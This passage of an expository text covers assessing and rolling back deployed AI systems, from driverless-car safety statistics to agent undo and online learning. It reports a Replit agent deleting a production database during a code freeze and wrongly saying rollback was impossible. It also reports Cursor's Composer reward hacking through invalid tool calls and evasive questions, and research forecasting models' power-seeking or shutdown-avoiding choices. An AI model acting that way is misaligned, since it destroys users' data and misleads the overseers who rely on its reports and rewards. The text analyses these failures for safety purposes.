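The calculations above assume that neither the system nor its environment changes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how a change in either affects the evidence. It starts with a car that does not change. If an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is 100 times as safe as human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% sure, it takes 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

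Suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles and the developer installs a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old evidence carries over completely. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million further miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version needed in total. The second version can need more miles because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the first, but has only a weaker belief that the second is no worse. The same calculation applies when a developer moves an unchanged car to a new city.

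The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. They describe several grounds for believing that a new version is no worse. The strongest is adding an independent safety monitor, because the new system should then fail only when the old one would also have failed. Removing a known fault is a weaker ground, since the repair may introduce another.

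Retraining provides neither, since D'Amour and colleagues found that even a new random seed can change how a model behaves under stress. A developer who retrains every week would therefore find it hard to justify 99% confidence that each version is no worse. One solution is to keep a simple safety monitor unchanged and rely only on its record, though that record may no longer apply if the retrained model fails in different ways.

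Changes in the environment are harder to control. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter accidents, and note that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a fleet will operate. Cases may also be related to each other, as when a long spell of good weather produces thousands of easy trips. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that when an assessor allows for this possibility, worst-case confidence rises at first as clean cases accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. This is because a very long clean record becomes easier to explain by unusually favourable conditions than by a safe system.

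### The first accident

In the simplest version of bootstrapping, one accident caused by the system's design shows that the system has a dangerous fault, and the horizon drops to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If a car should have less than one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. But a car that exactly meets the target has a 10% chance of an accident within the first 10 million kilometres, and about a 50% chance within 70 million. A large fleet of acceptable cars will therefore have accidents, so a rule that cuts confidence to zero after the first one is unsuitable for the fleet's whole life.

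The method of Zhao, Salako and colleagues can still be used after an accident, but by their formula, a car in which the assessor had 95% confidence after 69 million miles would need about 1.5 billion more after a single death. This is partly because, for an assessor who believes the car is excellent, the worst case is that an excellent car almost never kills anyone, so a death is very strong evidence that this car is not excellent. The calculation assumes that the developer leaves the car unchanged. If the developer tries to fix the cause, the assessor has to judge a new version.

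### Why failure records need detail

Salako and Muhammad show that how a developer records failures can also affect the result. They consider a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, and a coarse log records only that it failed.

The missing detail makes no difference until there is a failure. In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring the assessor's 95% confidence then takes about 10 billion more correct decisions with the coarse log, but about 10 trillion with a log that gives the type of failure. If the assessor also thinks it possible that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of mistake, no number of correct decisions is enough.

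Better records can make an assessor more cautious. Suppose the mistake was a missed danger. A sceptic could argue that a good monitor would hardly ever miss a danger, and that nearly all of its rare mistakes would be unnecessary interventions, so the missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. An assessor whose log doesn't record the type of mistake cannot make that argument, and ends up too confident even with the most pessimistic prior. Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence.

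These differences are between worst cases, and their size depends on assumptions such as a minimum rate of one in a million billion for each kind of mistake. A typical assessor with a coarse log would probably be wrong by much less. But recording the type of failure takes little effort, and the shop cannot always reconstruct it later, so it should note whether a grave error involved disclosing bank details, paying the wrong person or something else.

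### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

All these methods count a case without a failure only as a success. Engineers can learn more from a language model by giving it the same query many times, because it chooses its words partly at random and its answers vary. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, uses this to estimate the risk from failures that have not yet happened. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only harmless answers may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

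Small probabilities matter at scale. If a million queries each have a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Often, though, most of the risk comes from a few unusually dangerous queries, and a larger deployment will probably include worse ones than the test did. The method therefore extrapolates the upper tail of the distribution. It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$ and assumes that, for large $n$,

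$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to the size of the deployment.

For example, suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from $-6$ to $-4$. The line predicts that it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, which gives a probability of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

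To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger ones. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes and four models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error in that wider test was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

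The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of these cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones. This difference is important because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating and checking many full answers. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any query's probability of eliciting a harmful answer would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models with different standing instructions would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with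 12 for the simpler method. But these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently on a real task with no list of options.

The biggest assumption is that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers adapt to a model's defences and users find new uses for it. The largest extrapolation was also about a thousandfold, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment to estimate how much longer it can continue at low risk. A developer could use this estimate much like a confidence horizon, without claiming that the model has no dangerous fault. Recent real conversations, such as those Williams and colleagues replay, would be a better source of queries than invented ones, partly because models can often recognise invented tests.

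### Deploying without proof

A common goal for driverless cars is a *positive risk balance*, which means that they cause less harm than human drivers. Developers cannot prove this before release, because only a large deployment can provide enough miles. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose a different criterion, *positive trust balance*. A developer may deploy when the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of acceptable safety, even if much worse outcomes remain possible, but must reduce that uncertainty quickly once the cars are on the road.

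Under the rule, the developer tests as much as is practicable, follows established engineering standards, monitors operation and fixes the problems it finds, and maintains a safety culture that outsiders can examine. Monitoring has to include near misses, because people would die while the developer waited for a clear trend in fatal crashes. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that the initial standard can be lower because later updates will fix the faults. They also reject the claim that a company can neglect well-known practice for ordinary software because best practice for machine learning is still developing.

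One example test programme consists of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. Even if nothing goes wrong in these tests, rare events remain a problem. If there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each occurring on average once in 100 million miles, about 18 would probably be missing from the recorded data. Together, those 18 would occur about once every 5.5 million miles, so a car that could not handle them might be much more dangerous than a human driver.

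Positive trust balance is more realistic than demanding 275 million clean miles before the first release, and it covers engineering practices that a mileage count leaves out. Its weakness as an advance rule is that it sets no number. Two honest assessors could disagree about what counts as a "reasonable expectation", and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to judge its own expectation reasonable. A company can similarly abuse bootstrapping by inflating its prior, but a regulator can challenge a stated prior of 0.92, and the horizon then limits how far the company may expand before it has to reassess. The two approaches work well together, with the horizon setting the size of each step and positive trust balance setting the duties that come with it.

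Counting near misses could also allow larger steps. Suppose the shop's filter stops 100 messages with the wrong bank details for every one that gets through. If 40,000 requests pass without a blocked message, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15 near misses a day at full scale, or about one disclosure a week. This works only if the ratio stays the same, and a new version may make mistakes that the filter does not catch. Zhao, Salako and colleagues make a related objection to a popular measure for driverless cars, how often a human driver has to take over. They consider its trend useful for planning, but not a sound basis for a safety claim.

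## What can a rollback undo?

When the halt rule fires, the refund shop sends its traffic back to the incumbent. This stops the challenger from making new mistakes, but the customers it wrongly refused still don't have their refunds. Rollback restores the old service only if nothing the incumbent depends on has been removed or changed.

### What has to go back together

A model's decisions depend on more than its weights. Suppose both refund models score each claim for honesty, and the shop pays if the score reaches a threshold. The incumbent's threshold is 0.80. The challenger tends to give higher scores, so the engineers raised the threshold to 0.90 when they released the challenger. If they restore the incumbent's weights but forget to lower the threshold, the shop will refuse every claim that the incumbent scores between 0.80 and 0.90, all of which it used to pay.

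The same can happen with the prompt, the tools the model can call, the documents it looks up, and the *feature code*, which turns a customer's record into the model's inputs. It can also happen with *stored state*, such as notes about a customer that the model keeps between conversations. It is safest to give the whole set one version number and restore it as a unit. GitLab's *Model Migration Process*, a guide from a company that makes programming tools, calls for a new major version of the prompt when a feature moves from Claude 3.5 to 3.7.

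A rollback should leave some parts of the system as they are. If the shop lengthened its returns period last week, restoring last month's policy document would make the old model refuse valid claims. Engineers have to decide beforehand which parts belong to the model and which describe the world.

### From the alarm to the next attempt

*Statement 36* of the Australian government's AI guidance recommends automatic rollback for critical failures that an agency has defined in advance, and a human decision for everything else. In the refund shop, a crash or a leak of bank details should trigger an automatic rollback at any hour. After a small rise in complaints, a person should decide whether to roll back, because the rise may be a false alarm, or drift may have made the incumbent worse than the new system.

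Before switching traffic back to the incumbent, the engineers stop any automatic process that could release the faulty version again. They also check that the incumbent can handle all of it. If the challenger was serving half of all requests, the shop may have turned off half of the incumbent's servers, and sending all requests back would double the load on the rest. *Statement 36* recommends readiness checks before a service receives traffic.

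Some customers will be in the middle of a conversation with the challenger when the rollback starts. Letting them finish exposes them to the fault for longer, but if they are moved to the incumbent, it may misinterpret a conversation it did not generate. For refunds, passing these customers to a clerk is probably best.

The challenger has also written data. If it stored customer notes in a new format, the incumbent may not be able to read them, so engineers should keep the old format working until they no longer need the incumbent. They should also label each record with the version that wrote it so they can find the challenger's records later.

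Next, they check that the rollback restored the incumbent, for example by replaying a fixed set of requests and comparing the answers with those the incumbent gave before the rollout. Finally, they put the challenger on hold until somebody has found the cause and added a test for it. Otherwise, a scheduled release could reintroduce the same fault overnight.

### Fast and slow ways back

One way to switch versions is to keep two complete copies of the service running, one with each version, and send all traffic to one of them. Switching back takes seconds and the old copy can handle the full load, but the operator pays for twice the servers. A *feature flag* is a software setting that chooses the version for each request. GitLab puts new models behind such flags, gradually raises the share of users, and turns the flag off if there are problems. This is cheaper, but the flag reverses only what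 it controls. If the release also changed the feature code for everyone, turning off the flag leaves that change in place.

A gradual reversal gives the incumbent's servers time to start up but allows more mistakes. Suppose the shop cuts the challenger's share from 50% to 40% at once and then by another ten points every ten minutes. The challenger serves about 1,400 more requests before its share reaches zero. If it is right 96% of the time and the incumbent 98%, it makes about 28 extra mistakes. That is acceptable if the mistakes are wrong refund decisions, but not if they are leaks of bank details.

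### How much harm happens before the switch

The number of extra mistakes in a failed rollout is roughly

$$H = e \times s \times N \times (t_d + t_r)$$

where $e$ is the increase in the error rate, $s$ the challenger's share of traffic, $N$ the number of requests per hour, $t_d$ the time to detection and $t_r$ the time to reverse the release. The shop receives about 8,333 requests an hour. With the bad challenger at 50%, a detection time of 12 hours and a reversal time of 30 minutes, this gives 0.02 × 0.5 × 8,333 × 12.5, or about 1,040 extra mistakes. Reversing in one minute would prevent only about 40 of them, while halving the detection time would prevent 500.

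Fast reversal matters more when detection is fast. If clerks grade every decision at once, the sequential test needs about 2,050 requests per group to catch this challenger. The challenger makes 41 extra mistakes in that time, whatever its share of traffic. A 30-minute reversal adds less than one mistake if the challenger handles 1% of traffic, but 42 if it handles 50%, which roughly doubles the harm. If the shop instead learns the outcomes after two weeks, the challenger makes 28,000 extra mistakes at 50%, so the 42 added during the reversal hardly matter.

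The formula assumes that the harm ends when engineers roll the system back, and that they know what to roll back once they notice a problem. In two well-documented failures, one of these assumptions was wrong.

### Updates that went everywhere at once

The security company CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that neither precaution covered the frequent updates to its detection rules, which were configuration data and not an AI model.

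At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers around the world. One new rule checked a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20, so it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier rules had a wildcard in that position, which matches anything, so the mismatch went unnoticed in testing and in several successful releases.

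CrowdStrike reverted the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. The reversal protected computers that came online later, but staff had to repair many of the crashed ones by hand. About 99% of the Windows computers were back online by July 29, ten days after the reversal. CrowdStrike now sends rule updates to a canary group first and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step. Customers can choose when and where they receive the updates. The company also added checks on the number of inputs and promised to test rollback.

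Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine learning model to detect bots. The model reads a *feature file* that lists the traits it should consider. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network so the model could keep up with new kinds of bots. On November 18, 2025, a change in database permissions added duplicate entries to the file (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the software's limit of 200, and the program that routes traffic crashed.

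Engineers were introducing the database change gradually, but the file it produced went to the whole network. The gradual change made the fault harder to find, because each new file could come from an updated part of the database or an old one. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the team at first suspected an attack. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but the team needed about two more hours to establish that the file was the cause. Meanwhile, they moved some services to an older version of the routing program, which reduced the damage but didn't end it, because the older version read the same file. It did not crash, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people.

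The team stopped generating new files at 14:24 and sent out an earlier one at 14:30, about three hours after the errors began. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as users' input and add more switches for turning off features across its network. The plans it published that day did not include releasing the file in stages. In December, after another outage, the company said it would release configuration changes in stages too.

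Both companies had good reason to send these files out quickly, because attackers change their methods quickly. But both faults caused crashes almost immediately, so running the files on 1% of machines for even a few minutes would probably have exposed them.

### Repairing what the challenger did

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) separates three operations that researchers often group together as rollback: reverting what a system has stored, unwinding a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey describe any of the three, and the third is the rarest. The theory paper *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains part of the difference. Developers can always return an agent to an earlier point by deleting the later part of its *context*, the text it is working from, but whether they can reverse its effects on the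 world depends on what it did.

The shop has to find the challenger's mistakes before it can repair them. In the 12.5-hour example, the challenger made about 52,000 decisions, of which about 2,080 were wrong. Clerks would need 2,600 hours to check all 52,000 at three minutes each. The shop could instead run the same claims through the incumbent and have clerks check only those on which the two versions disagree. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, clerks would have about 3,000 claims to check, which would take 150 hours. They would miss mistakes that both versions make.

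The shop's next step depends on the mistake. It can pay a customer whom the challenger wrongly refused, although the customer has had to wait. It can ask a swindler to return money, probably without success. If the system sent someone's bank details to a stranger, the shop can warn the victim, but the stranger still knows the details.

Paying a refund late is a *compensating action*, a new step that makes up for an earlier one without erasing it. Database engineers have used such steps since the 1980s in a method called the *saga*, which pairs each step of a long task with one that reverses or offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this to AI agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the task, while STRATUS keeps a list of executed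 actions for a separate agent to undo. *POLAR* objects that in such systems people can check how actions would be undone only after the actions have happened. An operator would often want to check this before letting the agent begin.

### Agents that change outside systems

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he later wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback systems and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the most important change because it prevents this kind of deletion. The incident also shows that an operator should test the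 restore procedure rather than rely on the agent's description of it.

According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback restores the code, the database and the agent's conversation together. This keeps them consistent, since an agent will behave oddly if its conversation shows it creating a table that no longer exists. But the rollback also discards everything people have done since the last checkpoint. The research system *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores the agent's context and environment together, but it keeps a record of failed attempts so that the agent can avoid repeating them.

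Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have saved the complete earlier state, the agent or its operator must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The paper sorts actions into five classes by how far these conditions hold. The examples here are from the refund shop:

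| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | looking up an order | act alone |
| Restorable | editing a private note after saving a copy | act, then notify |
| Compensable | booking a courier that the shop can cancel for a fixed fee | ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | changing who can open customer accounts | ask each time |
| Irreversible | sending a customer's details to an outsider | never without approval |

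Restoring a saved copy can erase later work. In the paper's experiments, an agent edited a file, a person then changed another paragraph, and restoring the saved file erased the person's change every time. A method that compared the saved file, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the person had changed the same line, the method left the file as it was for a person to resolve. These tests were small and deliberately constructed, so they show how an undo can fail but don't measure how often it does.

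An agent may also not know whether its action took effect. Suppose the refund agent sends $80, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may get $160. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open models. The agents completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but after a lost confirmation they recovered correctly in only 47% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials.

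A common remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique number that the agent attaches to each request so the receiving system can ignore repeats. This eliminated duplicates in the three tasks where the receiving system supported it, but the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45% because many other systems did not support it. Keeping a private log of the agent's own actions barely helped, leaving the rate at 52%, because the agent could not tell from the log whether the payment had arrived. The shop should therefore let its agent query the payment provider before retrying a payment.

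### Approval before the point of no return

The remaining protection against an irreversible action is to ask a person for approval before taking it. This may require few interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions per task would ask for approval about once per task. However, the estimate relies on Claude's classifications, which Anthropic could not check against the underlying data, and the share would be much higher for a customer service agent that sends e-mail all day. Asking for approval at every step is less practical. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

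It can be hard to tell which actions need approval. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the paper's draft classifications with an AI assistant's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a stricter class. Even reading a web page can be irreversible if the request leaks private data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks on agents and found 29 in which they could identify the harmful action. Requiring approval for every change would have triggered a request before 18 of these actions. Also requiring approval for possible leaks after the agent had read data would have triggered one before all 29, with only nine more requests in 1,209 harmless runs. The recordings do not show whether people would have refused the harmful actions, and someone who approves hundreds of harmless ones may stop reading the requests.

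### Why a robot needs a physical check

A web service can return to its old version by sending requests to a different server, but restoring a robot's old skill leaves its arm wherever the new version left it. If the new skill fails while the gripper is holding a glass, the old skill may start as if the gripper were empty. Qin and colleagues therefore count a robot's rollback as complete only when the system has restored the old skill and rechecked that the robot's state satisfies its safety rules.

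An upgrade can also remove something the rollback needs. In one example, a new grasping skill uses 40% more force and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. Each grasp stays below the robot's hard safety limit on force, but the rollback procedure depends on the alignment check. The proposed gate therefore tests whether the robot can still recover from the new version's failures before allowing the upgrade.

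In simulation, the researchers disturbed the upgraded robot, for example with noisy sensors or delayed movements, and rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of cases. The rate fell to 58% when they calculated it without the recovery check at the gate. Real robots would probably do worse, because the simulator can put the arm back in its earlier position instantly, while a real arm has to move there without dropping the glass or hitting someone.

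### Versions that cannot be recalled or restored

A developer can withdraw a hosted model by switching off its servers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run it on their own computers and share copies. The developer can remove the official download and publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone delete the old one. Developers can delay the release of weights by staging access, but they have to run every test that might stop the release before it happens.

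Companies that build on a hosted model have the opposite problem, because they can't roll back to a model that the supplier has retired. GitLab aims to finish replacing a model two to four weeks before the supplier's cutoff date, so that it has some time to switch back if the replacement performs poorly.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model that had received the sycophantic update in April, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model's habits, and others missed its warmth or were attached to it. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, which it could do because it still had the weights and could run them. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. A replacement can be better on average but worse for people whose instructions, habits or attachments depend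 on the old version, so a developer should offer both for a while before removing the old one.

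## What happens when the system keeps learning from its own deployment?

A rollback works best when engineers know which version caused the damage. That is hard to determine if the refund model retrains every night on the day's claims, because each version learns partly from the mistakes of the one before. Restoring last week's weights leaves the mistaken examples in the training data, so the model will learn from them again at the next retraining. The shop therefore also needs a rule for when to freeze retraining, and it has to base that rule on evidence that the system helps to produce.

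### How use becomes training data

Clicks and accepted suggestions are the easiest feedback to collect and arrive within seconds, but they record what attracted people, which may differ from what helped them. Ratings come only from users who choose to rate, and they can reward flattery, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggested. When a clerk overturns a refusal, the correction supplies the right answer, though only for a mistake that somebody noticed. The final outcome of a task is closest to what the developer cares about, but it often arrives late and is known only for the action the system took.

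Suppose the refund model wrongly refuses 100 honest claims for parcels left with a neighbour, and 40 of those customers appeal. The shop's records now contain 40 known mistakes and 60 undisputed refusals. If the engineers treat undisputed refusals as correct, the next model trains on 60 honest claims labelled as dishonest and may refuse more claims like them. Once discouraged customers stop filing these claims, the measured error rate could fall even though the shop is treating its customers worse.

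One remedy is to have clerks decide a random sample of requests, whatever the model would have done, and to give those decisions extra weight in training. A sample of 500 a day would correct the labels of claims that customers still file, but it can't recover the claims they no longer file.

### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe such loops mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

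Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use. The loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a case $Z$. A model is *performatively stable* if

$$\theta_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable model is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data returns the same model.

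Suppose a website displays a kettle more prominently the more kettles it expects to sell. Weekly sales are 10 plus $e$ times the forecast, and the model uses each week's sales as its next forecast:

$$f_{t+1}=10+e\,f_t$$

With $e=0.5$ and a first forecast of 0, the next forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching 20. The distance to 20 halves every week, and at 20 retraining leaves the forecast unchanged, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With $e=1.2$, the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and 74.4, and they keep growing until something outside the formula stops them, such as an empty warehouse. The equation still has a fixed point, at −50, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it.

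The general result of Perdomo and colleagues is that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. The constant $\gamma$ is a minimum for how strongly the loss curves upwards, which gives each retraining a single best answer. With squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the kettle forecast converges if $e$ is below 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives the same condition for forecasts in general. Repeated updating settles from any starting point if the outcome always changes by less than a fixed fraction of the change in the forecast.

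Without these conditions, retraining may cycle between predictions without settling. For example, if a navigation app predicts a jam on a bridge, drivers avoid the bridge and it stays empty. The app then retrains and predicts a clear road, so drivers return and cause a jam. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues with the same structure, the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. They also show that retraining can fail to converge when any one of their conditions is missing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, repeats the warning.

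Neural networks generally do not meet the curvature condition, because many settings of their weights can fit the data equally well. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions rather than on its weights. An engineer still has to know how strongly the data react, which is usually unknown. The shop could measure this for the kettle by forecasting 20 in some randomly chosen regions and 30 in others. If average sales differ by 5, $e$ is about 0.5. For refunds, a small canary would probably underestimate $e$, since swindlers have little reason to study a version that decides 1% of claims.

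### A stable point can be a bad one

When retraining no longer changes a system, the model fits its present data. Another model might have produced better data, so stability alone is not enough reason to freeze the system.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable point from the *performative optimum*, the model with the lowest loss on the data that result from deploying it. They prove that the two are close when the data depend only weakly on the model and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with stronger dependence, in which retraining reliably converges to the only stable point, which is the worst available model.

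Suppose a music service chooses a level of promotion $\theta$ between 0 and 10 for a new band. Promotion costs $\theta^2/2$ and brings in revenue of $z\theta$, where $z$ is the public's interest in the band. Each round, the service treats the interest it observes as fixed and maximizes profit by setting $\theta=z$. But interest is 0.8 times the level of promotion, so each update cuts promotion by a fifth, from 10 to 8 to 6.4 and eventually almost to zero. Profit at a constant level is $0.3\,\theta^2$, so zero is the least profitable level, while staying at 10 would have earned 80 − 50 = 30 every round.

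A model can also have a very low loss and still do harm if the loss measures only accuracy. A bank whose high interest rates push customers into default may predict those defaults perfectly. If retraining has converged, the shop can conclude that more retraining of the same kind would waste computing time, but it needs other evidence to decide whether to keep the model.

### Live learning in a code editor

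Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the company described how it trains Tab on these choices, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. The method is *reinforcement learning*, in which training makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

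$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only if $p$ exceeds 25%.

Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. The training method needs data from the model being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Accepted suggestions per request therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from showing users fewer suggestions they did not want.

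Pressing Tab measures quality imperfectly, because programmers often accept code before they know whether it works. Rejections can be misleading too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user was only answering the phone.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. It collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. Before release, it tests the new version for significant regressions, using its own CursorBench among other tests. In an A/B test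 of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

The team also describes two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a software tool, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of interactions with edits fell until the team noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

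Cursor argues that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. This is plausible for failures that users can see, but much less so for hidden security flaws or flattery that users enjoy. The argument also assumes that users' displeasure affects the reward, and in both of Cursor's cases the reward calculation left out something users would have disliked.

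Frequent updates also leave little time to judge each one. If a harmful effect takes two weeks to appear, a team that updates every five hours will have released about 67 more versions by then. Small losses can also add up. If a check lets each version be 0.1 percentage points worse than its predecessor, performance could fall by more than three points in a week without any version failing the check. Developers can guard against this by keeping a fixed older version running for a small random group of users and comparing every new version with it.

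Slower updates would leave more time for checks but make training less efficient, because more of the data would come from outdated versions. Longer tasks may make slower updates necessary. In March, Composer received most of its feedback within an hour, and the team expected background agents to get user feedback less often. In May, Cursor added that when one reward covers hundreds of thousands of tokens, it is hard to tell which of the agent's decisions earned it.

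Cognition, which also makes coding agents, describes a loop in which engineers interpret the feedback. They saw that their agent lacked an efficient way to find where code was defined and used, so they built tools for this, added them to both the product and the training environment, and retrained the agent. This is slower than updating the weights directly from users' clicks, but it requires someone to understand the problem before the model changes.

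### Learning through the public web

Even a frozen model can influence its successors. People post a chatbot's better answers online, and developers collect text from the web to train the next model. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT-3.5 was trained on web data from after GPT-3's release, including text that users had generated with GPT-3.

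The researchers imitated this process with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, on three kinds of planning problem: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The model attempted 1,000 tasks of each kind. A program discarded every plan that failed, much as users tend to share answers that work. They trained the next generation on the successful answers from all generations so far, keeping only the shortest plan for each task. After five generations, the number of solved tasks rose by 196% for blocks, 401% for rovers and 196% for Sokoban, averaged over three runs. Later generations also found longer plans. With blocks, the original model rarely got beyond 20 steps, while the fifth generation produced many plans of up to 35.

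Selection accounted for most of the gain. In the blocks puzzle, the original model solved 52 tasks and the fifth generation solved 154. Without selection, the fifth generation solved only 79, although it trained on 4,017 answers, compared with 356 with selection.

The researchers also prove that this selection amounts to reinforcement learning. A standard method called REINFORCE changes a model in the direction

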